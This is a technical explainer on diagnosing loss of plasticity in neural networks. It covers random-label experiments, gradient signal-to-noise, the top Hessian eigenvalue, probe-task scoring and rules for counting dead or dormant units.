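# Diagnosing whether a neural network can still learn: dead units, gradient signal-to-noise and the top Hessian eigenvalue

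## Plasticity, trainability and the three signals

Plasticity is a neural network's ability to learn new things through further training. A network that has trained for a long time, especially on changing data, can lose some of this ability and learn a new task more slowly or less well than it did earlier, or than a freshly initialised copy would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It matters when a network must keep learning. A reinforcement learning agent, for example, learns from targets that shift as the agent changes. Large models also train in phases such as fine-tuning, alignment and continual updates, and according to *Local Redundancy* (2026), a paper on measuring plasticity, loss of plasticity in an early phase compromises learning in later ones.

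### A network that memorises random labels

A small experiment isolates loss of plasticity. A small network trains on a few thousand images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, with each image given a random label from 0 to 9 regardless of the digit it shows. Once the network has memorised the labels, they are reshuffled, and training continues on the same images from the current parameters. This is repeated many times. Each round is as hard as the one before, so a network that kept its plasticity would learn the fiftieth set of labels as fast as the first.

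Such a network consists of units in layers. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient is the list of the loss's first derivatives, one per parameter, and a small enough step against it lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes too much computation, so training estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares,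 so that parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment on 5,000 MNIST images, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. Training diverged within a few reshuffles. Most of the ReLU units got stuck at zero, and the network did no better than trivial guessing on a task that a fresh network could solve perfectly.

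The optimiser caused the collapse here. Just before a reshuffle, the network has memorised its labels, so its gradients are tiny and so are both of Adam's running averages. After the reshuffle, the loss and the gradients jump. With Adam's default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the average of the gradients adjusts in about ten steps, but the average of their squares takes about a thousand, so for a while Adam divides a large number by a small one. If the old gradients were negligible and the new ones hold steady, the update reaches about six and a half times the learning rate after ten steps. With a decay rate of 0.9 for both averages, it never exceeds the learning rate. When Lyle and colleagues made that change and also used a larger constant in the denominator, the collapse did not occur.

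Loss of plasticity also happens without a blow-up. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 1,280 images for 200 epochs (full passes through the data) per set of labels. Their ReLU network reached a low error on the first few sets. Its error then rose from one set to the next until it exceeded that of a network with no activation function, which can represent only linear functions. A network with the smooth tanh activation kept its plasticity on this problem but lost it on the full MNIST dataset.

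The test is still in use. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) takes its 1,200-image version from *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023). The test is harsh, since real data streams rarely change so suddenly that they contradict everything the network has learned. Most research on plasticity loss assumes abrupt changes of this sort, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is less severe when the task changes gradually.

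### Forgetting, generalising and learning

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, which is different from catastrophic forgetting, the better-known tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, note that a network's performance on past tasks may stay intact while its ability to learn further ones decays. In the random-label experiment, forgetting is desirable because the network has to overwrite the old labels with new ones that contradict them.

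Generalisation is harder to separate from plasticity. Kumar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of plasticity loss, a reduced ability to fit incoming data and a reduced ability to perform well on unseen data. The first is a loss of trainability, the part of plasticity concerned with lowering the training loss on a new task. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that a network may still update its parameters effectively yet fail to generalise to new examples. Random-label tasks isolate trainability because the labels contain nothing to generalise from. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) therefore reports only training accuracy on its random-label task.

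Other well-known results do not separate trainability from generalisation. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network. They measured accuracy on 200 held-out photographs per task, so the fall could come from worse fitting, worse generalisation or both.

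Trainability also has a formal definition. Lyle and colleagues start from a checkpoint, meaning the saved parameters θ of a network at one moment of training. They run an optimiser from θ on many randomly drawn objectives and write

P(θ) = b − (average final loss),

where b is the loss of some simple baseline. The change in plasticity over a stretch of training is P at the end minus P at the start. The baseline cancels, and a negative result means that the network has lost plasticity. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tie trainability to one task at a time. Their measure is the k-step gain, the fraction of its loss that a checkpoint removes in k gradient steps on that task.

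Whether a network has "lost plasticity" depends on what a paper compares it with. Wang and colleagues found that the gain rose steeply over the early tasks, perhaps because they taught something useful for similar later ones, and then declined. A network checkpointed during the decline can therefore be worse than its own best and still better than a freshly initialised copy.

These ideas came together between about 2020 and 2024, though there were earlier hints. In the early 2000s, psychologists training small networks found that examples added late in training ended with higher error than the original ones, even after equal practice. In 2017, Achille, Rovere and Soatto showed that training on blurred pictures harmed later learning from the sharp originals. Ash and Adams reported in 2020 that a network trained first on part of a dataset ended up worse than one trained on all of it from the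 start. Reinforcement learning researchers then gave related effects several names, including "capacity loss" and "primacy bias", before "loss of plasticity" became the usual term around 2023. Most of the explanations still in use, including inactive units and vanishing curvature, date from these years.

### What one gradient step can achieve

Let L(θ) be the loss on the current task, as a function of the network's parameters θ, and let g be its gradient. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along that direction. If the eigenvalue is large, the slope changes quickly as the parameters move that way. If it is near zero, the slope hardly changes, though the slope itself may be steep.

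For a small move δ, the loss is approximately quadratic:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Plain gradient descent moves by δ = −ηĝ, where η is the step size and ĝ is the gradient of a mini-batch. Putting this in gives

L(θ − ηĝ) − L(θ) ≈ −η gᵀĝ + ½ η² ĝᵀHĝ

If the curvature is at most β in every direction, then ĝᵀHĝ is at most β‖ĝ‖², where ‖ĝ‖ is the length of ĝ.

The remaining step is to average over the random choice of mini-batch. Write ĝ = g + ξ, where the noise ξ is zero on average. The average of gᵀĝ is then simply ‖g‖². The squared length expands to ‖g‖² + 2gᵀξ + ‖ξ‖². Its middle term averages to zero. Its last term averages to σ²/B, where B is the number of examples in the batch and σ² is the gradient variance: the expected squared distance between one example's gradient and g, summed over all parameters. So

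E[change in L] ≤ −η‖g‖² + ½ η²β(‖g‖² + σ²/B)

This is the descent inequality, which Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) derive in this way from the quadratic expansion in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*. Wang and colleagues use a stricter version, which holds exactly if β bounds the curvature everywhere. ReLU networks do not quite meet that condition because the ReLU has a kink at zero. The argument fits Adam even less well because Adam's rescaled update no longer points along the gradient. Baveja and colleagues still apply the inequality to Adam, replacing η with an effective step size (the size of the update after Adam's rescaling).

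The first term on the right is the progress from following the slope, and it grows in proportion to η. The second is a penalty for curvature and noise, and it grows with η², so the inequality also limits the step size. As a made-up example, let ‖g‖² = 1, β = 10, σ²/B = 10 and η = 0.01. The progress term is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.0055, so the loss should fall by at least 0.0045 on average. Tripling the noise term σ²/B raises the penalty to 0.0155, and doubling the curvature β instead raises it to 0.011. Cutting ‖g‖² to a quarter leaves 0.0025 of progress against a penalty of about 0.0051. Any one of these changes removes the guarantee that the loss will fall on average. The loss may still fall, because β describes the worst direction and a real step rarely points straight along it.

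### Where the signals enter

A dead unit outputs zero on every input in the sample. A ReLU unit does this when its weighted input sum is never positive, so a small change in its incoming weights doesn't change its output, and their gradient is zero. Joudaki and colleagues prove that if this holds for every input the network receives, the incoming weights stay frozen under any mini-batch. The outgoing weights also have zero gradient, because each of them multiplies a zero. In the network of Lyle and colleagues, one dead unit in the first hidden layer zeroes 1,809 entries of g, which correspond to 784 incoming weights, a bias and 1,024 outgoing weights.

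A dead unit removes the same entries from every example's gradient as from the average gradient, so it removes noise along with signal. The inequality therefore doesn't determine how much progress is lost for a given fraction of dead units. A network with half its units dead could still have a strong, low-noise gradient through the other half. If a whole layer is dead, nothing before that layer can learn.

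The gradient signal-to-noise ratio, ‖g‖² / (σ²/B), compares two quantities that appear in the inequality. When it is small, most of each update is random and the penalty comes mainly from noise. A larger batch or a smaller step would reduce this penalty.

The top Hessian eigenvalue, λ₁, which many papers call sharpness, serves as an estimate of β. The estimate is local: it is valid only at the parameters where λ₁ was measured, whereas β has to hold along the whole step. λ₁ also describes the curvature in only one direction and doesn't show how many other directions have any.

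The three signals describe one step on one task, whereas plasticity concerns many steps on a future task. The choice of data therefore determines what a signal can show. A network that has just memorised its labels has a near-zero gradient on them, which is normal. When the labels change, the gradient, its variance and λ₁ all change at once, but the fraction of dead units does not, because the images and parameters are the same. Counting dead units requires only inputs, while the other two signals also require labels, and so some idea of what the network will have to learn next.

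### Why use signals at all

The obvious way to find out whether a network can still learn is to train a copy of it on a probe task, a task used only for this test. This can take a lot of compute. Lyle and colleagues paused every 5,000 training steps to fit ten random targets for 2,000 steps each, which is 20,000 steps of probing for every 5,000 of training. The result also depends on the choice of task, and a bad result doesn't identify the cause. The diverging Adam run and the slowly failing ReLU network would both do badly on a probe, although changing the optimiser's settings fixed the first and the second has no such simple remedy.

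A signal that takes little compute to measure and appears in the descent inequality could make loss of plasticity easier to diagnose and help identify its cause, but only if the signal tracks the ability to learn, which is far from certain. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that researchers still disagree about what drives loss of plasticity. Baveja and colleagues show pairs of networks in which the same indicator changes in the same way but only one network stops learning.

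Two questions apply to each signal. The first is whether it tracks plasticity, the ability to learn, across networks, optimisers and tasks. The second is whether it predicts loss of plasticity, so that its value at one checkpoint shows how well that network will learn next. A signal that changes only after learning has slowed can pass the first test and fail the second.

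## Measuring the ability to learn directly, with a probe task

Probing a checkpoint means pausing the training run, copying the network and its optimiser's running averages, and training the copy on the probe task for a fixed number of steps. After the loss is recorded, the copy is discarded and the main run resumes. Repeating this at regular intervals gives a record of plasticity over the whole run, which can be used to check the signals that take less compute to measure.

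Papers differ in the probe task, the number of steps, the optimiser's starting state, the network they compare with and how they turn the resulting losses into a score. Any of these choices can reverse the conclusion about whether a network can still learn.

### Choosing the probe task

Lyle and colleagues studied reinforcement learning agents, whose future tasks nobody can list in advance, so they wanted a probe that favours no particular kind of task. Their probe keeps inputs the agent has already seen and gives them new targets:

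g(x) = a + sin(10⁵ f(x; ω₀))

Here f(x; ω₀) is the output of a network with the same architecture and fresh random parameters ω₀. Because of the factor of 10⁵, a change of only 0.001 in that output takes the sine through about sixteen full cycles, so two similar inputs get practically unrelated targets between a − 1 and a + 1. The targets are still a fixed function of the input, so a network can memorise them. Each new draw of ω₀ gives a new set of targets.

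The offset a is the checkpoint's own mean prediction. An agent's network typically predicts future reward, so its predictions move away from zero as the agent gets better at collecting reward, while a fresh network's predictions average close to zero. If the targets were centred on zero and a trained network predicted about 10 for every input, its squared error would start near 100, and it would have to use part of its training budget to shift its whole output down. A fresh network would start with a much smaller error and look more plastic for that reason alone.

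The offset a corrects only the mean of the predictions. If a checkpoint's predictions have a standard deviation of 3 around their mean, its initial loss on these targets is about 9.5, with 9 from that spread and 0.5 from the sine. The network could remove about 95% of the loss by flattening its output to the constant a, without fitting any individual target. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding the sine term to each prediction. Their target is y = f_θ(x) + sin(ε), where f_θ(x) is the checkpoint's own prediction and ε is a random angle drawn anew for each input. Every checkpoint then starts with a loss of about 0.5.

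Random targets test whether a network can fit arbitrary data. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that other targets might give different results. Someone who knows what kind of task the network will learn next can use that kind as the probe instead. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a series of tasks that each shuffle the pixels of MNIST images in a new way, and set aside ten more shuffles as probes. They also probed the same networks on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. For a language model, the probe can be a language left out of its training data.

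Even a direct measurement of plasticity may not predict success at the main task. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents to control simulated robots while adding noise to what the agents observed, and throughout training they probed the network that predicts reward. With a four-legged runner, most agents that did no better than random actions had also suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity. With a humanoid, agents often failed under strong noise even when they had lost only a little plasticity. With an easier two-legged walker, the more plastic agents ended with slightly lower scores. A probe can show whether lost plasticity is the problem, but an agent can also fail because its task is hard.

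### Steps, optimiser state and comparison network

Lyle and colleagues chose a budget of 2,000 steps because it kept the experiments short and still gave fresh networks enough time to solve the probe. In a convolutional network trained on image-based tasks, early checkpoints reached a low probe loss quickly, while later ones made slower and more erratic progress but did not level off at a higher loss. A much longer budget might have let the later checkpoints catch up, which would have hidden the decline.

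One remedy is to measure at several budgets, meaning numbers of updates. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* compares trained and fresh convolutional networks after 780, 2,340 and 7,800 updates on a task. A gap that closes with more updates suggests that the trained network learns more slowly, while a gap that remains suggests that it can't reach the same loss at all. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* proposes averaging the score over all budgets, giving less weight to larger ones. This avoids choosing a single budget but requires choosing how fast the weight shrinks.

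A probe's result depends on whether the copied network inherits the optimiser's state or starts with a fresh one. In the Adam collapse described earlier, a copy of a checkpoint saved just before the labels change will take oversized steps on new labels if it inherits Adam's tiny running averages, and it may diverge. With a fresh optimiser, the same copy will probably learn the new labels without trouble, because its weights are still sound. The first probe tests whether the run can continue as it is and the second tests whether the weights can learn, so running both helps to locate the fault. In the reinforcement learning tests of Lyle and colleagues, resetting only the optimiser's state did not improve plasticity, which suggests that the damage there was in the weights.

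Resetting Adam's state means resetting its step counter as well as zeroing its averages. Adam uses the counter to correct for averages that start at zero. If the counter stays at a large value, Adam applies almost no correction, and the first updates are several times too large, which is the kind of jump the reset is meant to prevent.

The probe's optimiser can also differ from the one used in training. Wang and colleagues trained with Adam but probed with plain gradient descent, so their probe can't detect a fault in Adam's running averages.

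A loss is also hard to interpret without another network to compare it with. A fresh network shows whether starting over would work better, and an earlier checkpoint from the same run shows when the decline began. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* trains a fresh network on the same task, with the same sequence of mini-batches and number of updates, starting from a zero Adam state, and repeats the comparison over ten random seeds. Using the same task and mini-batches removes differences in task difficulty and data order.

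### Turning losses into a score

The k-step gain of Wang and colleagues, which they use as the yardstick for ranking cheaper diagnostics, is

G⁽ᵏ⁾(θ) = (L(θ) − E[L(θₖ)]) / L(θ)

where L(θ) is the checkpoint's loss on the probe task, θₖ are its parameters after k steps of mini-batch gradient descent, and E averages over the random choice of mini-batches. If L(θ) is already zero, they set the gain to zero. A gain of 1 means that training removed the whole loss, 0 means no progress, and a negative value means that the loss went up. They divide by the initial loss because a checkpoint that is close to solving the task has little loss left to remove, which doesn't make it less trainable.

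To estimate the gain, they use 10,000 examples of the probe task. Starting from the checkpoint, they take k steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and four examples per step, then compute the loss on all 10,000. For each of k = 1, 10 and 100, they average the results over 128 runs with different mini-batches. At k = 100, this takes 12,800 small steps for each checkpoint and task. Because the training examples come from the same 10,000 used to compute the final loss, the gain mostly measures fitting and is weak evidence of generalisation.

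Bordne and Biedenkapp use the same fraction with their own targets, but they set their negative values to zero before averaging. A copy whose loss exploded then counts the same as one whose loss didn't change, so it's better to report exploded losses separately.

Different scores can rank two checkpoints in opposite orders. Suppose that, within the same budget, checkpoint A goes from a loss of 2.0 to 0.5 and checkpoint B goes from 0.6 to 0.3. A has the higher gain because it removes 75% of its initial loss and B removes 50%, but B ends with the lower loss. The plasticity measure of Lyle and colleagues would also rank B higher, because it subtracts the final loss from a fixed baseline.

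*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* adds a further measure, because a network may fail to reach a low loss simply by being too small to represent the answer. It subtracts the lowest loss L* that the architecture could reach, and scores the fraction of the remaining, achievable loss that training removes:

ρ = 1 − (L(θₖ) − L*) / (L(θ) − L*)

For A and B, the ranking then depends on L*. A scores higher if L* is below 0.25, B scores higher if it is above 0.25, and they tie at 0.25. L* is usually unknown, but for a large network that memorises random labels it is close to zero, so the score is nearly the same as the k-step gain.

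| Score | A (2.0 → 0.5) | B (0.6 → 0.3) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| Loss removed | 1.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Gain (fraction of loss removed) | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Fraction of achievable loss removed, if L* = 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.94 | B |

Final loss better predicts which checkpoint will perform better on the task after this much training. Gain is closer to the ability to change, but it overstates this ability for a checkpoint that starts badly. A network that has just memorised one set of ten-class labels will be confidently wrong about the next set, and its loss might start at 8. It could reduce the loss to 2.3 just by assigning equal probability to all ten classes. That is a gain of about 0.7, even though the network has learned nothing about the new labels. It is therefore worth recording the initial loss, the final loss and the loss of a trivial guess together.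 If every checkpoint starts at the same loss, as with the targets of Bordne and Biedenkapp, gain and final loss always rank the checkpoints the same way.

### Using the main run as its own probe

When training consists of a series of separate tasks, each new task can serve as the probe, without copying the network. The usual measure is online accuracy, the accuracy on each mini-batch just before the network trains on it. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* averages online accuracy over all the mini-batches of a task. A downward trend in this average across equally hard tasks indicates plasticity loss. The average is the area under the task's learning curve divided by the task's length, so if two networks reach the same final accuracy, the one that learns faster scores higher.

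The same paper also averages online accuracy over the entire run to choose hyperparameters. This average may not reveal a decline, because a network with 95% accuracy in the first half of the run and 55% in the second has the same average as one that stays at 75%.

The method depends on the tasks being equally hard. *Local Redundancy* uses the series of two-class ImageNet tasks described earlier. The 1,000 classes give about 500,000 pairs, and a random sample of 3,000 pairs has no trend in difficulty. Individual pairs still vary in difficulty, so the paper scores each checkpoint by its average accuracy over the next ten tasks. It then removes whatever the task number alone can predict. Otherwise, any quantity that drifts steadily during training would correlate with a steady fall in accuracy, even if the two were unrelated.

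Repeating the same tasks is another way to keep difficulty constant. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on a sequence of ten kitchens in a cooking game, then repeated the sequence. They compared the area under the reward curve on each later pass with that on the first. The average shortfall was 17% with three passes and 20% with ten. They also compared the reward at the end of each pass, which shows whether the agents eventually reach the same level.

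### How earlier tasks can hide the loss

Earlier tasks often teach a network something that helps with later ones, and this transfer can hide a loss of plasticity. In the cooking game, the agents had already seen every kitchen by the second pass. Anything they remembered would have helped them, so the measured shortfall may understate how much plasticity they lost.

Suppose a fresh network starts a new task at a loss of 2.3 and reaches 0.4 within the budget, while a network trained on similar tasks starts at 1.0 and also reaches 0.4. The trained network probably has the higher online accuracy because it was ahead from the start. But it removed only 60% of its starting loss, against 83% for the fresh network, and comparing final losses alone would not reveal this problem.

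Transfer can also raise the gain, as it may have done in the early tasks of Wang and colleagues.

Benchmarks differ in how much they let a network reuse what it learned on earlier tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, a four-layer network trained on random MNIST labels fell from 100% training accuracy to chance within 50 tasks. On a series of 100 tasks that shuffled the pixels of handwritten characters, test accuracy fell by only about 10%. The paper suggests that the network could reuse image features it had already learned. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one is training accuracy and the other is test accuracy, on different datasets. Still, a mild decline on shuffled pixels is weak evidence that a network has kept its plasticity.

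Almost nothing a network has already learned helps it fit random targets, so they largely remove the head start that transfer gives. Using them alongside familiar held-out tasks gives more information than either probe alone. A checkpoint that does well on the familiar tasks but badly on random targets probably depends on transfer, and is likely to learn poorly when given a different kind of task.

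### Abrupt and gradual change

A probe with random targets changes the task suddenly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tests how much the suddenness matters. For random labels, it moves each image's label in steps from the old class to an even spread over all classes, and then to the new class. A step size of 1 makes the change abrupt, while a step size of 0.02 gives 49 intermediate stages between two tasks. For text, it replaces a growing share of the old task's examples with examples from the new one.

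The networks lost less plasticity when tasks changed in smaller steps. On random MNIST labels, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks when the change was abrupt. A step size of 0.5 reduced the drop, and a step size of 0.02 kept accuracy nearly perfect throughout. A small language model that had to learn a new letter cipher for each task showed the same pattern, and it failed after about 12 tasks when the change was abrupt.

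The paper also proves that gradient descent can keep up with gradual change, assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped around the current solution and that each small change of task only slightly stretches or turns the bowl. Gradient descent then follows the bottom of the bowl as it moves. New labels may not change the loss this way, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

These experiments measure accuracy on the changing data itself, so they don't show whether the same networks would pass an abrupt probe. A checkpoint that fails on random targets may still cope with slowly changing data, in which case the probe would overstate the problem. Online accuracy on the stream is a fairer test for such data. Another option is to make the probe gradual by blending its targets with the network's current predictions over several stages. The extra stages add training steps, so an abrupt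 probe used for comparison should run for the same total number of steps.

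## Counting dead and dormant units

Counting dead units takes only one forward pass on a batch of inputs. But papers use at least half a dozen counting rules, often under the same name, and the same layer can be 20% or 60% "dormant" depending on the rule.

### Why a dead unit stays dead

The chain rule shows why a dead ReLU unit gets no gradient. If z = w·x + b is the unit's weighted input sum and h is its output, one example's gradient for the incoming weights is

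∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · φ′(z) · x

where φ′(z), the slope of the ReLU, is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a dead unit the middle factor is always zero, but the first factor usually isn't. The loss might fall a good deal if the unit produced an output, but the zero slope stops that information from reaching the weights.

Gradient descent therefore can't revive the unit, and something else has to make z positive on some input. New data may do this, and if the unit is in a later layer, its inputs may also shift as earlier layers keep training. Adam keeps moving the weights for a while after the gradient vanishes, because its running average still holds old gradients, but this usually pushes the unit further in the direction that turned it off. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, doesn't change the sign of z if it shrinks w and b by the same factor. If it leaves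 the bias alone, as many training recipes do, z drifts towards b, and the unit comes back if b is positive.

Silent units seldom come back in practice. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studied DQN, an agent that learns to play Atari games by predicting future reward. In the second-to-last layer of its network, units that had gone silent mostly stayed silent for the rest of training. When the researchers removed every silent unit they found during training, the agent scored as well as it did without the removals. Removing a unit that outputs zero can't change the network's predictions at that moment, so this result shows that the units would not have become useful later.

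### Zeros on a sample

The strictest count is the fraction of a layer's H units that output zero on all N inputs in a sample:

dead fraction = (1/H) Σᵢ 1[hᵢ(xₙ) = 0 for every n]

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a convolutional layer, the unit to count is the channel, because one set of weights slides over every position in the image. A channel is dead only if it outputs zero at every position of every image. Counting positions separately would produce many "dead" units whose weights still learn from other positions.

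A finite sample of inputs can overstate the number of dead units but never understate it. A unit that fires (gives a positive output) on a fraction p of inputs looks dead on N independent inputs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a unit that fires on 1% of inputs, that probability is 0.53 with 64 inputs, 0.37 with 100 and about 0.00003 with 1,024. A sample of 100 would therefore make about 370 of 1,000 such units look dead. Reducing each unit's probability of looking dead to 5% takes about 300 inputs. Consecutive frames of a video game resemble one another, so a sample of them must be larger to be as reliable.

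Sokar and colleagues estimated their counts from batches of 64. They compared batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 and found about the same percentage of dormant units each time. That comparison used a looser threshold, which counts weak units as well as silent ones, so it doesn't show how large a sample the exact-zero count needs.

Some papers count units that rarely fire, rather than only those that never do. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) counted the units that were active less than 1% of the time. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 photographs, adding five new classes at a time and keeping the old ones. The number of these units rose rapidly, and the network's final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes. In another experiment, an agent learned to make a simulated ant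 walk. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and most of its network's units went dormant during the run.

Joudaki and colleagues call a unit dead if its output is smaller than 10⁻⁷ on more than 95% of inputs. A unit that fires on 4% of inputs is dead by this rule, although it still gets a gradient on those inputs. *SingularClip* (2026), a paper on a method for maintaining plasticity, uses the word "dormant" for units that almost no input activates.

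A related quantity is easy to misread. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning*, use the fraction of active units, which is the average firing rate of a layer:

FAU = (1/H) Σᵢ P(hᵢ(x) > 0)

They label 1 − FAU the fraction of dead units. In a newly initialized ReLU layer, each unit typically fires on about half of its inputs, so 1 − FAU would be about one half even though no unit is dead. When Sun and colleagues trained a vision transformer (an image network built on attention) on 200 tasks in a row, 1 − FAU rose in its feed-forward layers. Some units may have died, or all of them may have fired less often, and the average doesn't show which happened.

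Counting units with constant output works even for activation functions that saturate at nonzero values. The count includes every unit whose output has zero standard deviation over the sample, such as a dead ReLU unit or a tanh unit stuck at 1. The output of such a unit carries no information about the input and acts only as an extra bias for later layers. Some of these units can still learn. For example, a ReLU unit with zero incoming weights and a positive bias has a constant output, but its slope is 1. The rule also needs a small tolerance, because in floating-point arithmetic the output of a nearly stuck tanh unit varies in the last few digits.

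### The dormant score

Sokar and colleagues wanted to catch weak units as well as silent ones, so they scored each unit by its mean absolute activation relative to the average of its layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ( (1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)| )

Here E averages over the sample. A unit is τ-dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ. With τ = 0, the number of τ-dormant units equals the exact-zero count.

Under the paper's formula, the scores in a layer average 1, so they sum to H, the number of units, and not to 1 as the paper states. Code written to make them sum to 1 would count too many units as dormant. In DQN's fully connected layer, which has 512 units, the average score would be about 0.002. At τ = 0.025, a unit would then need nearly 13 times the layer's average activation to avoid being counted as dormant.

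A layer of five units might have mean absolute activations of 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.9 and 4.0. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its mean absolute activation. The table gives the share of dormant units at three thresholds, both for this layer and after two changes to it.

| Threshold | Original layer | Every activation divided by 100 | Largest activation raised from 4 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
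| τ = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| τ = 0.025 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| τ = 0.1 | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Shrinking all of a layer's activations a hundredfold doesn't change the dormant count, because the layer's average shrinks with them. For a ReLU network this is mostly an advantage, because dividing a layer's outputs by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the network's predictions the same. But the count can't detect a layer whose activations have all shrunk together.

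The last column shows a side effect of the normalisation. The unit at 0.9 hasn't changed, but the layer's average has risen to 10.2, so the unit's score drops to 0.09 and it becomes dormant at τ = 0.1. A rising dormant fraction can therefore come from a few units growing very large. Plotting the count at τ = 0 alongside the count at τ = 0.1 helps to distinguish this from units dying.

If every unit in a layer is dead, each unit's score is 0 divided by 0. Computers store this as "not a number", and comparing that with any threshold returns false. Code that doesn't guard against this will report that the layer has no dormant units.

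Some papers count dormant neurons without the normalisation. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) credits its dormant-neuron measure to Sokar and colleagues but counts units whose activation is below a fixed cut-off such as 10⁻⁵. In the example, this gives 20%, and the figure stays the same if all the layer's activations shrink a hundredfold. If they shrink ten-thousandfold, it rises to 60%, even though the units' relative activations haven't changed.

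The dormant score and the firing rate also measure different things. A unit that fires on 0.5% of inputs, with an activation 100 times the layer's average when it fires, has a score of 0.5 and isn't dormant at any of these thresholds. A unit that fires on every input at 1% of the average is dormant at τ = 0.025, though its slope is 1 on every input. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which studies firing rates and uses τ = 0.01, notes that a unit that never fires is dormant, but a dormant unit may still fire.

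Papers also differ in how they combine layers. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *DrM*, divide the number of dormant units in the whole network by its total number of units, which gives wide layers most of the weight. DQN has convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 64 channels before its 512-unit layer. If all 32 channels in the first layer died, the agent would no longer respond to the screen, yet those channels make up only about 5% of the network's units. Units in later layers would then output zero or another constant, depending on their biases. Reporting each layer separately is safer.

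### Counting by gradient

Since a dead unit matters because it gets no gradient, one can look at the gradient directly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, propose GraMa, which has the same form as the dormant score but replaces activations with gradient magnitudes:

Gᵢ = E‖∇ᵢL(x)‖ / ( (1/H) Σₖ E‖∇ₖL(x)‖ )

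Here ∇ᵢL(x) is the gradient at unit i for one example, and a unit is inactive if Gᵢ ≤ τ. Liu and colleagues prove that a dead ReLU unit always has Gᵢ = 0.

As printed, the formula differentiates the loss with respect to the unit's output h, and for a dead unit that derivative is usually not zero. The proof multiplies it by the ReLU's slope and the unit's inputs, which gives the gradient of the incoming weights, and that gradient is the one to compute. The formula also averages the size of each example's gradient, whereas training software stores a gradient already averaged over the batch. Examples that pull a weight in opposite directions cancel in the stored gradient, so a unit can look inactive even when individual examples give it nonzero gradients.

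A unit can also have a zero gradient without being dead. If all its outgoing weights are zero, its output doesn't affect the loss, so its incoming weights get zero gradient. The usual way to reset a unit leaves it in this state for one step, so a count of zero-gradient units taken just after a reset will include every unit the reset has repaired.

GraMa needs a loss and therefore labels, and its value can change as soon as the task does. In return, it covers networks where activations mislead. Liu and colleagues list three such cases:

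- In a residual network, several branches add up before the activation function, so the sum says little about the units in each branch.
- A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero, can have an output near zero and still learn.
- A normalisation layer rescales the values before the activation function, so a small output no longer says much about the unit itself.

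They tested this on BRO-net, a residual network with normalisation, while it learned to make a simulated dog walk. Resetting units according to their activations missed many units with small gradients and reset many that had large gradients but a weak output at that moment. Resetting by GraMa raised the reward on all four control tasks they tried with this network. It also beat activation-based resetting in a plain network when they replaced the ReLU with tanh or sigmoid. Of 1,000 units that GraMa flagged early in training, none later recovered by rising above the threshold of 0.0095.

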